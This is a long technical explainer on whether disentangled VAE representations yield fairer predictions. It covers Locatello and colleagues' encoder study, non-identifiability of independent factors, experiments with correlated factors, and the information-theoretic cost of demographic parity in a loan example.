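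The result doesn't depend on the coins being fair. If $P(Y=1)=b$ and $P(S=1)=q$, the gap is $b(1-b)/(1-bq)$, which is positive unless everybody has the same Y. With fair coins, $I(S;Y \mid x)$ is about 0.19 bits, even though $I(S;Y)$ is zero. A more ordinary classifier, which always picks the likelier label, is even less fair. With fair coins, it approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

Locatello and colleagues warn that the example is a worst case, and that in such cases there may be no representation that allows predictions to be both good and fair. In the credit example, suppose a classifier approves good records with probability a and empty files with probability c. The approval rate is c in group 0 and (a + c)/2 in group 1, so the rates are equal only if a = c. The only fair classifier therefore ignores the file. An encoder can't help, because a reliable borrower's file in group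 0 contains no evidence of reliability.

The counterexample therefore depends on lost information, and mixing alone would not produce it. If the observation were x = Y + 2S, x would still mix both factors, but the four cases would give four different values. A perfect classifier could then recover Y from x and would satisfy parity.

However, an image can mix its factors in very complicated ways, and a real classifier trained on limited data may not learn to undo the mixing. Its training doesn't directly reward separating Y from S. This second source of unfairness is the one a better representation might remove.

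Suppose the code has a coordinate $z_Y$ that depends only on Y and a coordinate $z_S$ that depends only on S. Then $z_S$ adds nothing to a prediction of Y:

$$P(Y \mid z_Y, z_S) = P(Y \mid z_Y).$$

The best classifier ignores $z_S$, and its predictions satisfy parity because $z_Y$ is independent of S. Nobody has to delete a coordinate or know which attribute is sensitive, which makes the idea appealing in the setting that Locatello and colleagues consider, where S is unrecorded, perhaps for privacy reasons. They concede that such a classifier may be less accurate than the best one that uses x directly.

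The argument requires S and Y to be independent. In the loan table they are dependent, so $z_S$ helps predict repayment whenever $z_Y$ does not fully determine it, and the best classifier would use $z_S$.

### A study of 12,600 encoders

The researchers reused 12,600 encoders from an earlier project to test whether more disentangled codes lead to fairer predictions in practice. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues had trained these encoders for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), using six variants of the VAE, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, on seven image datasets. For each variant and dataset, they used six penalty strengths, and for each strength, 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training). All six variants encourage independent coordinates without using labels.

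Four of the datasets are versions of dSprites, with plain, coloured or noisy images, or with patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background. The others are Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, which show cars, toys and simple solids. The factors are independent in all seven datasets. A later study deliberately introduced correlations between some factors.

For each encoder, the fairness study took every possible pair of factors, with one as Y and the other as S. It then trained gradient boosted trees, a classifier that adds up many small decision trees, to predict Y from the code, using 10,000 labelled examples. This gave more than 90,000 classifiers. Because the researchers had access to the process that generates the images, they could intervene on S, setting it to one value after another, and compare the resulting predictions with the overall ones:

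$$\text{unfairness}(\hat{Y}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_s TV\big(P(\hat{Y}),\,P(\hat{Y} \mid S=s)\big).$$

Here |S| is the number of values S can take, and TV is the total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities for each outcome. Since nothing else affects S in these datasets, intervening on S gives the same distribution as observing it, so a score of zero means demographic parity. In the coin example, the overall rate of positive predictions is 1/2 and each group's rate differs from it by 1/6, so the score is about 17%.

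The worst encoders scored 15–25% on five of the seven datasets. Each score is an average over all of an encoder's pairs of factors, so some pairs must have been at least that bad. Other encoders scored much lower on the same images, which means the choice of code matters even when S and Y are independent.

The researchers then compared unfairness with six measures of disentanglement. Higher scores on five were consistently associated with lower unfairness. The exception was Modularity, which uses mutual information to check whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor. DCI Disentanglement had the strongest association. To compute it, one trains a classifier to predict each factor from the code and records how important each coordinate is for each prediction. A coordinate gets the maximum score if it is useful for only one factor and zero if it is equally useful for all. The DCI score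 averages these coordinate scores, giving more weight to the more important coordinates.

One reason to expect this association is that, in the implementation *Challenging Common Assumptions* describes, the importance figures come from gradient boosted trees, the same type of classifier as in the fairness test. A high DCI score therefore means that trees predicting Y and trees predicting S rely on different coordinates. Parity requires nearly the same thing of tree-based predictions, so the association might be weaker with another type of classifier.

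### Adjusting for accuracy

Accuracy complicates the comparison because codes that allowed more accurate predictions were also fairer and more disentangled. When S and Y are independent, only errors can produce a parity gap, so accuracy and fairness are bound to be related. With two groups of equal size and a binary target, the gap is at most twice the error rate, so a classifier with 95% accuracy can't have a gap above 0.10.

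To separate the two effects, Locatello and colleagues adjusted each encoder's disentanglement scores by subtracting the average scores of the five encoders closest to it in accuracy. If an encoder has a DCI score of 0.5 and its neighbours average 0.4, its adjusted score is 0.1. They did the same for unfairness. Overall, more disentangled codes were still fairer than similarly accurate alternatives, but the correlations were weaker and there were several exceptions. Adjusted Modularity did not predict fairness well. On Shapes3D, neither did the adjusted BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, which test whether the code reveals which factor was held fixed in a batch of images. On SmallNORB, the adjusted scores that failed to predict fairness were DCI, the mutual information gap, Modularity and SAP, which compares the two coordinates that best predict each factor.

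The association with accuracy suggests a simple way to choose a code when nobody has recorded S. In each trial, the researchers picked a dataset, a seed, a target and a sensitive factor at random, trained a classifier on each of the matching codes and selected the most accurate classifier. That classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one in 84.2% of trials.

This rule requires labels for Y, many encoders to choose from and, most importantly, independence between S and Y. In the loan table, even the perfect predictor violates parity, so choosing the most accurate classifier could easily mean choosing a less fair one.

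### Why the correlation does not settle the matter

These results compare encoders that differ in many ways at once, and no experiment varied how disentangled a code was while keeping everything else about it the same. Locatello and colleagues say that a different set of methods and settings might show a different relationship. They also explain that accuracy is a reliable guide to fairness only if disentanglement is the sole common cause of both, which they consider unlikely.

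Another plausible cause is how much information a code retains. A code that records every factor clearly makes classifiers more accurate, which reduces unfairness, and it may also get a better disentanglement score. *Challenging Common Assumptions* raises this possibility about accuracy, noting that some of the scores may partly measure how informative a code is. Adjusting for accuracy only partly solves this problem, because two codes with the same average accuracy can still be informative about different factors. The study is good evidence that one can often find fairer codes among the more disentangled ones, but weaker evidence that making a given code more disentangled would make it fairer.

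Results on real faces are also less encouraging. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, *README* (2020) reports that β-VAE and FactorVAE produced only slightly fairer predictions than a plain VAE. The paper attributes the small gains to training without labels for S. The FFVAE, which uses those labels, did better.

### Independence does not identify the factors

The argument for separate coordinates assumed that an encoder had already found them. Training for independence can't guarantee this, even if the true factors are independent and the data is unlimited. The factors are not identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions do not determine them, even if we ignore harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

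A Gaussian example shows why. Suppose two independent factors generate the data: $z_1$, a person's age, and $z_2$, their creditworthiness, both on a scale where they follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$\hat{z}_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat{z}_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each new number mixes age and creditworthiness equally. Yet the new pair is also a pair of independent standard Gaussians. The joint density of the original pair is

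$$p(z_1,z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{z_1^2+z_2^2}{2}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation leaves that distance unchanged. As Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, points out, one can rotate purely Gaussian factors in any way without altering the distribution of the data. A VAE's decoder can simply undo the rotation before it produces an observation, as *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) explains. Both codes then match the prior, generate the same data and have a total correlation of zero.

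The two codes are very different for fairness. Let S be 1 if someone is older than average ($z_1 > 0$) and Y be 1 if their creditworthiness is above average ($z_2 > 0$), so that S and Y are independent. With the original code, a user who deletes $z_1$ can predict Y perfectly and fairly from $z_2$. With the rotated code, a user who deletes $\hat{z}_1$ has only $\hat{z}_2$, and the best prediction is Y = 1 whenever $\hat{z}_2 > 0$. This prediction is right 75% of the time, but it approves 75% of the younger people and 25% of the older ones, a parity gap of 0.5.

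A classifier that keeps both rotated coordinates could still recover creditworthiness from their sum. But decision trees split on one coordinate at a time, so they can only approximate the diagonal boundary with many small steps, and the errors may differ between age groups.

The theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions* extends this to all independent factors with a probability density. For any such set of two or more factors, it states, there are infinitely many invertible functions f that preserve the joint distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. The proof constructs them in four steps:

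1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting vector, or apply a similar distance-preserving transformation, so that every coordinate mixes all the others.
4. Reverse the first two steps, which restores the original distributions.

Suppose an unsupervised method finds a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the factors z. Another model, with factors f(z), fits the data equally well, but the code is entangled with respect to f(z). The method uses only the data, so it cannot determine which model is true.

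A much older version of this problem arises in independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent sources from mixtures of them, such as single voices from recordings of several people talking. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that non-Gaussian sources can be recovered if the mixing is linear, because rotating them changes their joint distribution. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps when the mixing is arbitrary and nonlinear. They trace the reason to a construction that Darmois published in 1952 and call the newer theorem a slight variation on it.

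Applied to income and age, Darmois's construction replaces each person's income with its percentile among people of the same age. The percentile is independent of age because at every age it is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The construction also works with any other starting variable, such as a mixture of age and income. Each choice gives two independent coordinates from which one can reconstruct the data, so independence alone can't single out age as a factor.

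### What extra assumptions and labels can do

The theorem covers arbitrary models of the data, but real data may have more structure. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs suitable built-in preferences, called inductive biases, and data that fit them. For instance, most VAE encoders add noise to each coordinate separately, which may favour some rotations of the code over others. According to *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022), limiting the decoder to certain functions can determine an ordinary VAE's code up to a rotation or reflection, but this still leaves the problem in the example above.

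Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. They assume that small changes in different factors move the observation in perpendicular directions, and that how those directions vary meets a technical condition. Independent factors are then identifiable without labels as long as at most one is Gaussian. These are extra assumptions of the kind the impossibility theorem requires, so the two results are compatible. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) likewise treats unsupervised disentanglement as generally unidentifiable without additional structure.

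In experiments, the built-in preferences of existing methods were unreliable. *Challenging Common Assumptions* reports that the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and estimated total correlation, did not reliably identify the good encoders. The expanded version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions.

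The experiments also revealed a problem with the independence penalties, which act on codes that include the encoder's noise, although users normally take only the mean that the encoder outputs. As the penalties became stronger, the estimated total correlation of the noisy codes generally fell, while that of the means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means directly. The estimates are only approximate because they assume Gaussian codes, but a low total correlation during training is clearly weak evidence that the code a classifier receives will have independent factors.

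*Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) reports that imprecise labels for 0.01–0.5% of the data were enough to train and identify disentangled codes on seven datasets. Pairs of images can serve a similar purpose. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) considers pairs that differ in only some of their factors, like two nearby frames of a video. It proves that knowing how many factors changed is enough to identify the factors from such pairs, even without knowing which ones changed. These pairs rule out a rotated code, because a change in age alone would alter both of its coordinates.

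The training method compares the codes of the two images and averages the coordinates that differ least, so those coordinates can record only what the images share. On five datasets, reconstruction error tracked unfairness as closely as the disentanglement scores did, and computing it requires no labels for S or Y. When the paired images differed in one factor, encoders selected by this error gave fairer classifiers than unsupervised encoders selected by accuracy. The identifiability proof still assumes that the true factors are independent, and the fairness test used the same setup as in 2019, with a sensitive factor unrelated to the target.

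## What encoders learn when the true factors are correlated

The factors in Locatello and colleagues' datasets were independent, but people's characteristics rarely are. Tall people tend to have long feet, and in the loan table members of group 1 repay more often. In *Is Independence all you need?*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied what a VAE learns without labels when the factors are dependent. They proved that a model with independent coordinates can match such data only by mixing the factors. In their experiments, trained encoders mixed the factors when the correlation was strong.

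### Why a model that fits the data must mix the factors

When the vector of true factors $c$ has correlated entries, its joint distribution $p^*(c)$ is not a product of separate distributions, but the VAE's prior $p(z)$ is. Proposition 1 of the paper states that, under these conditions, some entangled model can reach the highest possible likelihood, but no disentangled model can.

The short reason is that changing each coordinate separately cannot remove dependence. A disentangled code stores each factor in its own coordinate, though perhaps on a different scale, so $z_1 = g_1(c_1)$ and $z_2 = g_2(c_2)$. One coordinate might give height in inches and the other foot length as a shoe size. Converting the units doesn't make height independent of foot length, and the same is true of any invertible functions $g_1$ and $g_2$:

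$$I(z_1;z_2) = I(c_1;c_2).$$

If the true factors are dependent, the coordinates of a disentangled code are too, so the code cannot follow a prior that assumes independent coordinates. An encoder can produce independent coordinates only if at least one of them depends on more than one factor.

The proof also shows how much likelihood disentanglement costs. Träuble and colleagues assume that the decoder first turns the code into factors and then turns the factors into an observation exactly as the real process does. Each decoder then implies some distribution of the factors, $p_\theta(c)$, and its average log-likelihood falls short of the best possible value by

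$$D_{KL}\big(p^*(c)\,\|\,p_\theta(c)\big).$$

This is exact if every observation reveals its factors, which is roughly true of clean synthetic images. With a disentangled code, $p_\theta(c)$ is a product of separate distributions, so the divergence cannot be zero. It is smallest when each of those distributions is correct, and it then equals the total correlation of the true factors. For two factors as weakly dependent as S and Y in the loan table, this minimum would be 0.096 bits per observation.

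The proposition describes the best possible model. In practice, training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood and may not reach that model, so a VAE can still learn a disentangled code, especially if doing so lowers the likelihood only slightly. Methods such as FactorVAE add a total correlation penalty to the ordinary objective, which penalises a disentangled code further when the factors are dependent.

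### A worked example with height and foot length

Suppose height $c_1$ and foot length $c_2$ are standard Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.8. Their mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-0.8^2) \approx 0.74$ bits, so a disentangled model loses at least 0.74 bits of log-likelihood per person.

An entangled model can avoid this loss by using the sum and the difference:

$$u = \frac{c_1+c_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{c_2-c_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

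Here u measures a person's overall size, and v measures how long their feet are compared with their height. The variance of u is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1.8, and the variance of v is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.2. Their covariance is zero, and for jointly Gaussian variables this means that they are independent. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives two coordinates, $z_1 = u/\sqrt{1.8}$ and $z_2 = v/\sqrt{0.2}$, that match the prior exactly. The decoder recovers the factors as

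$$c_1 = 0.95\,z_1 - 0.32\,z_2, \qquad c_2 = 0.95\,z_1 + 0.32\,z_2.$$

Each coordinate now mixes height and foot length.

Other codes fit equally well, because rotating the pair $(z_1, z_2)$ doesn't change its distribution. One keeps height unchanged and replaces foot length with its deviation from the value predicted from height, $(c_2 - 0.8c_1)/0.6$. That code would be more useful for fairness, since a user could delete the height coordinate and the remaining one would contain no information about height. Without labels, however, nothing in the training objective identifies height as the factor to keep intact.

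*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) explains why training favours size and difference instead. The paper proves that rotating the code changes neither the likelihood nor the lower bound if the encoder's noise can rotate with it. But in practice a VAE encoder adds noise to each coordinate separately, which favours decoders in which small changes to different coordinates move the output in perpendicular directions. In the example, changing $z_1$ moves height and foot length in the direction (0.95, 0.95), and changing $z_2$ moves them in the perpendicular direction (−0.32, 0.32). The code that keeps height has directions (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.6), which are not perpendicular.

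Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding uncorrelated directions of high variance, would find the same two axes. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) prove in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that the columns of the best linear VAE's decoder are the scaled principal components. If the observation consists of the two measurements plus a little noise, those components are size and difference. In images, the axes need not mix the two factors equally, because they also depend on how strongly each factor changes the pixels, and because the result of Rolínek and colleagues for nonlinear decoders holds only locally.

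Simon and colleagues also conclude that a factorized prior is not enough to explain why VAEs disentangle. In their account, VAEs succeed mainly on synthetic data with well-separated factors and fail on more complex data, such as data with dependent structure.

The example also shows how an encoder can lose a factor. Lucas and colleagues study posterior collapse, in which a coordinate ignores the input and contains only noise. In a linear VAE, the coordinate for a principal component collapses once the decoder's assumed noise variance reaches the component's variance. The difference coordinate therefore collapses at a noise variance of 0.2, and the size coordinate at 1.8.

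Raising β in a β-VAE has the same effect on training as raising the noise variance. If the variance is 0.05, the difference coordinate collapses at β = 4 and the size coordinate at β = 36. Between those values the code contains only size, so no classifier can use it to determine whether a person is tall for their foot length.

### Five correlated datasets

To test real encoders, Träuble and colleagues sampled training images in which two factors were correlated, while all the others were uniform and independent. They made five datasets from three image collections:

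- Shapes3D, with the size of the object correlated with the viewing angle (azimuth)
- dSprites, with a shape's orientation correlated with its horizontal position
- MPI3D, photographs of a robot arm, with the positions of two of its joints correlated
- Shapes3D, with the object's colour correlated with its size
- Shapes3D, with the object's colour correlated with the viewing angle.

If both factors run from 0 to 1, the sampling distribution is

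$$p(c_1,c_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c_2-c_1)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Most images lie in a band around the diagonal. The width of the band is σ, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The researchers used widths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, plus an uncorrelated control, but only the two narrower widths for the colour datasets. For continuous factors, the formula gives correlation coefficients of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16 for these widths, so the strongest correlation is close to the one in the worked example.

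The six methods were the same as in the fairness study by Locatello and colleagues: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TC-VAE, AnnealedVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. Each encoder had 10 coordinates. Training each method at six penalty settings with five random seeds gave 180 encoders for each combination of dataset and correlation strength, and 2,880 in total.

The researchers inspected some of the encoders by changing one coordinate at a time and looking at the decoded images. With strong correlations on Shapes3D, they typically found two coordinates that each changed both size and angle. One moved the image along the band and the other moved it across, as in the example with height and foot length.

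### Measuring the entanglement of one pair

Träuble and colleagues measured this across all the encoders with a score for each pair of factors. The score uses the same kind of importance figures as the DCI score, which show how much each coordinate helps gradient boosted trees predict each factor. The researchers drew a graph linking each factor to each coordinate, weighted the links by importance, and deleted all links below a threshold. A pair's score is the highest threshold at which a path still connects its two factors.

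Suppose one coordinate has an importance of 0.5 for predicting size and 0.4 for predicting the angle. The path through this coordinate remains until the threshold passes 0.4, so the pair scores 0.4 if no other path remains at a higher threshold. A high score means the two factors share important coordinates.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
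| Shapes3D, size and angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites, orientation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |
| Shapes3D, colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D, colour and angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.09–0.10 |

The scores for the correlated pair are averages over 180 encoders, and the last column gives the median score of the other pairs. Every row with a control shows more entanglement as the correlation strengthens. The effect is large on Shapes3D, where the score for size and angle rises from 0.08 to 0.38, and much smaller on dSprites and MPI3D.

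A second version of the score, based on mutual information instead of tree importances, helps to interpret the smaller effects. On dSprites it rises from 0.14 without correlation to 0.34 at σ = 0.2. On MPI3D it rises only from 0.49 to 0.54, while the median of the other pairs stays near 0.25. The encoders evidently mixed the two joints even when the joints moved independently, so MPI3D provides little evidence about the effect of correlation.

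The results for individual methods fit the explanation in Proposition 1. FactorVAE, whose total-correlation penalty assumes independent factors, separated size and angle very well on uncorrelated images (average score 0.03) but very poorly at σ = 0.2 (0.48), where that assumption is false. At σ = 0.7, where a disentangled code reduces the likelihood only slightly, the encoders could still mostly separate the two factors.

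### Why overall scores can miss the problem

The usual measures of disentanglement give one number for the whole code. Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend in these scores as the correlation increased, whether they used correlated or uncorrelated images for evaluation. Someone who checked only the overall score could conclude that an encoder had coped well with the correlation.

Averaging is part of the reason. Shapes3D has six factors, which form fifteen pairs. If fourteen pairs have an entanglement score of 0.09 and the other rises from 0.08 to 0.38, the average rises by only 0.02. Ordinary variation between training runs can easily hide such a change.

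The BetaVAE score can miss entanglement because it relies on a linear classifier. According to Träuble and colleagues, it would be perfect for any linear transformation of the true factors. The code with size and difference axes would therefore get a perfect score. When the researchers evaluated the measures on the two correlated factors alone, only the DCI score clearly tracked the entanglement.

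This casts doubt on earlier evidence from Chen and colleagues, who concluded from a small experiment with correlated images of 3D faces that β-TC-VAE can help to separate correlated factors. Träuble and colleagues point out that this conclusion relied on an overall score, the mutual information gap, and that the experiment did not examine the structure of the code in detail.

### What "unfair" means in these experiments

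Träuble and colleagues also treated one correlated factor as S and the other as Y. On Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D, predictions became more unfair as the correlation grew stronger. How serious this is depends on how the researchers computed the unfairness score.

The main text describes the unfairness score as a variant of demographic parity that uses mutual information between codes and factors. The appendix instead describes the score of Locatello and colleagues, computed only for the correlated pair. That score is the average total variation between the overall predictions and the predictions for each value of S. The appendix is probably right, since its description matches the paper that both passages cite. Neither passage states whether the images for this test came from the correlated distribution or a balanced one, in which S and Y are independent.

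In the height example, let S be 1 for people of above-average height and Y be 1 for people with above-average foot length. A classifier predicts Y from the size coordinate, the difference coordinate, or both.

| Coordinates used | Accuracy, correlated population | Parity gap, correlated population | Accuracy, balanced population | Parity gap, balanced population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 0.59 | 100% | 0 |
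| Size only | 90% | 0.80 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Difference only | 60% | 0.20 | 75% | 0.50 |

In the correlated population, even a perfect prediction has a parity gap of 0.59, so any accurate classifier would become less fair as the correlation rises, whatever code it uses. In the balanced population, a perfect prediction has no gap, so any unfairness comes from the code or from how the classifier uses it. In the table, deleting one of the mixed coordinates doesn't make the prediction fair in either population.

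Two details suggest that the unfairness score was measured on balanced images. First, Locatello and colleagues describe their test as an intervention on S, which would break the correlation between an object's size and the viewing angle. Second, some encoders trained on paired images, one of the remedies in the same paper, scored zero. An accurate classifier cannot score zero on correlated images, though these encoders may have come from the uncorrelated control.

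If this reading is correct, a classifier is unfair in these experiments when its predictions change with S even though Y is unrelated to S in the test images. For example, it might predict a different viewing angle just because the object is larger. That would be a fault of the learned code and classifier, separate from the dependence between S and Y in the training data. Träuble and colleagues conclude that correlation substantially worsens the unfairness that Locatello and colleagues found with independent factors. On the other reading, we could not tell from the experiment whether the encoder adds unfairness or only preserves a real difference between groups.

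### Combinations that the encoder has not seen

The encoders mixed the factors but kept the information about them. Träuble and colleagues took the Shapes3D encoder with the highest DCI score at σ = 0.2 and gave it images that break the correlation, such as a large object at a small viewing angle. The model reconstructed the images correctly. They describe the probability of these combinations in training as numerically zero, though the formula makes the most extreme combination about four millionths as likely as one on the diagonal.

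The researchers then plotted the codes on the two mixed coordinates. Images with the same object size fell along slanted lines, as did images with the same viewing angle, and the two sets of lines formed a tilted grid. Unfamiliar combinations of size and angle landed where the grid lines would meet if extended beyond the training data. Encoders trained on the colour datasets behaved similarly, even though colours have no natural order.

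The height example has the same structure. A person two standard deviations below average height, with feet two standard deviations longer than average, has a size coordinate of 0 and a difference coordinate of about 6.3. This combination is extremely unusual, but the linear decoder still recovers both measurements exactly. A neural decoder isn't guaranteed to work so far from its training data, so the successful reconstructions are informative. However, they come from visual checks of a few encoders, most of them chosen for high DCI scores. An encoder whose difference coordinate had collapsed would fail to reconstruct such combinations.

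For fairness, the result matters most for people who don't fit their group's pattern, such as reliable borrowers in a group that mostly defaults. Their codes can still distinguish them from typical members, although no single coordinate separates group membership from reliability. Because the codes retain this distinction, Träuble and colleagues could later untangle many of them with a small number of labels.

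### Experiments with several correlations

A sensitive attribute such as sex usually correlates with many characteristics, but Träuble and colleagues correlated only two factors at a time. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) extended the experiment to two and three correlated pairs with σ = 0.1, a correlation coefficient of about 0.94. They also correlated one factor with all the others, with σ = 0.2. They trained on correlated images and measured DCI on uncorrelated ones. The table gives the median scores for β-VAE, out of 100.

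| Training images | Shapes3D | dSprites | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 70.7 | 32.2 | 25.6 |
| One pair | 71.6 | 9.5 | 20.5 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 7.5 | 23.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | – | 11.6 |
| One factor with all others | 38.0 | 11.4 | 11.8 |

On Shapes3D, correlating one pair of factors has no visible effect on the overall score, which agrees with the earlier study. Correlating three pairs cuts the score almost in half, and on dSprites a single pair reduces it by about 70%. The overall score can therefore reveal the problem in some cases, but a stable score is poor evidence that an encoder has separated the factors. In the setting most relevant to fairness, where one factor is correlated with many others, the score fell by roughly half or more on all three datasets.

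Roth and colleagues also report that raising β on correlated Shapes3D images made disentanglement worse, which they attribute to the false assumption of independence. This fits Proposition 1, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that assumption, because a higher β also removes information, as the collapse of the difference coordinate illustrates.

A more recent experiment changes the training objective. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) presents a method that doesn't penalise dependence between coordinates. It rewards codes whose parts can be recombined into valid images. On Shapes3D, its DCI score was 0.837 without correlation and between 0.798 and 0.806 with one, two or three correlated pairs. (The paper calls the setting "0.1 correlation", but 0.1 is the band width σ, so the correlation is in fact very strong.)

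With three correlated pairs, the β-VAE in the earlier study by Roth and colleagues lost almost half its score on the same image collection. The contrast suggests that requiring independent coordinates causes much of the problem, and that dependence in the data alone does not force an encoder to mix factors. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different networks and the newer one used only three random seeds.

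Researchers have also begun to report dependence separately from disentanglement. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) supplements five existing scores with three new measures: the average correlation between the learned factors and recorded background variables, the distance between the code's correlation matrix and that of an uncorrelated code, and the average variance that each factor explains. Separate figures let readers see whether a code has independent parts without taking independence as proof that each part captures a true factor.

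The data in all the image experiments are much simpler than data about people. The researchers knew every factor, chose the form of each correlation and could generate balanced test images. In a lending dataset, nobody has a complete list of factors, and measuring how entangled two factors are requires labels for both. Sex and ethnicity are also categories rather than positions on a scale, so the Gaussian axes are only an analogy for them. Träuble and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to high-resolution images and real-world tasks.

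The six methods in their main experiment also differ from most fairness methods because they use no labels for S. The FFVAE of Creager and colleagues uses such labels, and it removed most of the parity gap on correlated dSprites images. Labels can determine which rotation an encoder learns, but they do not remove the constraint behind Proposition 1. If $z_S$ records height, an independent $z_X$ can at most record how far a person's foot length deviates from the length predicted from their height.

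## Why independence and accuracy conflict when groups differ in the target

If groups of applicants repay at different rates, a code that is independent of the group S has to lose information about repayment Y. This is true even for an ideal encoder that knows every applicant's group and whether each will repay, so labels, more data or a different training objective cannot remove the conflict. They can help with the problem in the last section, where VAEs without labels for S mixed factors that a better method might have kept apart.

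### A proof for perfect codes

In *FADES*, Jang and Wang (2024) argue that methods with a task part and a sensitive part have contradictory goals if both parts must be accurate and independent of each other. If Y and S are correlated, accurate predictions of them are correlated too, so the parts that produce them cannot be independent. In photographs of faces, for example, baldness is informative about both hair colour and gender. Jang and Wang warn that ignoring the contradiction can make training unstable and worsen the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

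They make this argument in words, but it follows directly from the data-processing inequality. Suppose that $z_Y$ determines Y through some function g, and $z_S$ determines S through some function h. Processing either part cannot add information about the other, so

$$I(z_Y;z_S) \ge I(g(z_Y);z_S) \ge I(g(z_Y);h(z_S)) = I(Y;S).$$

In the loan table, the right-hand side is 0.096 bits, so no pair of perfect parts can bring the FFVAE's penalty to zero.

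With imperfect parts, the chain rule gives

$$I(z_Y;z_S) \ge I(Y;S) - H(Y \mid z_Y) - H(S \mid z_S).$$

If the parts are independent, the remaining uncertainty about Y and about S must add up to at least 0.096 bits. An encoder could meet this bound by making only $z_S$ less accurate, but that would not make the predictions fair, because a $z_Y$ that determined Y would still carry information about S.

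Demographic parity for every later classifier requires $z_Y$ to be independent of S itself. This costs more than 0.096 bits. The best possible code for the loan applicants has three values:

| Code | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 32 repayers | 32 repayers |
| Middle | 36 repayers | 36 defaulters |
| Low | 32 defaulters | 32 defaulters |

Each value of the code is equally common in both groups, so the code contains no information about S. Everyone with a high code repays, and everyone with a low code defaults. But half of those with a middle code repay, so that code doesn't help predict repayment. Since 36% of applicants have a middle code, $H(Y \mid z_Y)$ is 0.36 bits, out of the one bit in Y.

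No other independent code can do better. If the groups' repayment rates at some code value are $p_1$ and $p_0$, the uncertainty about Y at that value is at least $|p_1-p_0|$ bits. These differences must average at least 0.36 across all values, because the overall repayment rates differ by that much. Y and S share only 0.096 bits of information, but making a code completely independent of S loses at least 0.36 bits of information about Y, nearly four times as much.

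### The cost in wrong decisions

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, measure the cost in errors. They call the share of a group with Y = 1 its base rate, which is 0.68 in group 1 and 0.32 in group 0. If $\text{Err}_s$ is the error rate in group s, every predictor that satisfies demographic parity has

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ge \big|P(Y=1 \mid S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid S=0)\big|.$$

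The proof is short. A group's approval rate can differ from its base rate only through errors, and each error changes the number of approvals by one. The difference between the two rates is therefore at most the group's error rate. Under parity, both groups have the same approval rate r, so in the loan data

$$\text{Err}_1 + \text{Err}_0 \ge |0.68 - r| + |r - 0.32| \ge 0.36.$$

At least one group must have an error rate of 0.18 or more. Because the groups are equally large, the average error is also at least 0.18.

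A lender who uses the three-valued code can attain this minimum by approving high codes and refusing low ones. The lender also has to treat middle codes the same way in both groups, and there are several ways to do so:

| Decision on middle codes | Approval rate in each group | Errors in group 1 | Errors in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 68% | 0 | 36 defaulters approved |
| Refuse all | 32% | 36 repayers refused | 0 |
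| Approve a random half | 50% | 18 repayers refused | 18 defaulters approved |

The error rates add up to 0.36 in every row, but parity doesn't determine which group bears the errors, or whether they are bad loans or missed opportunities.

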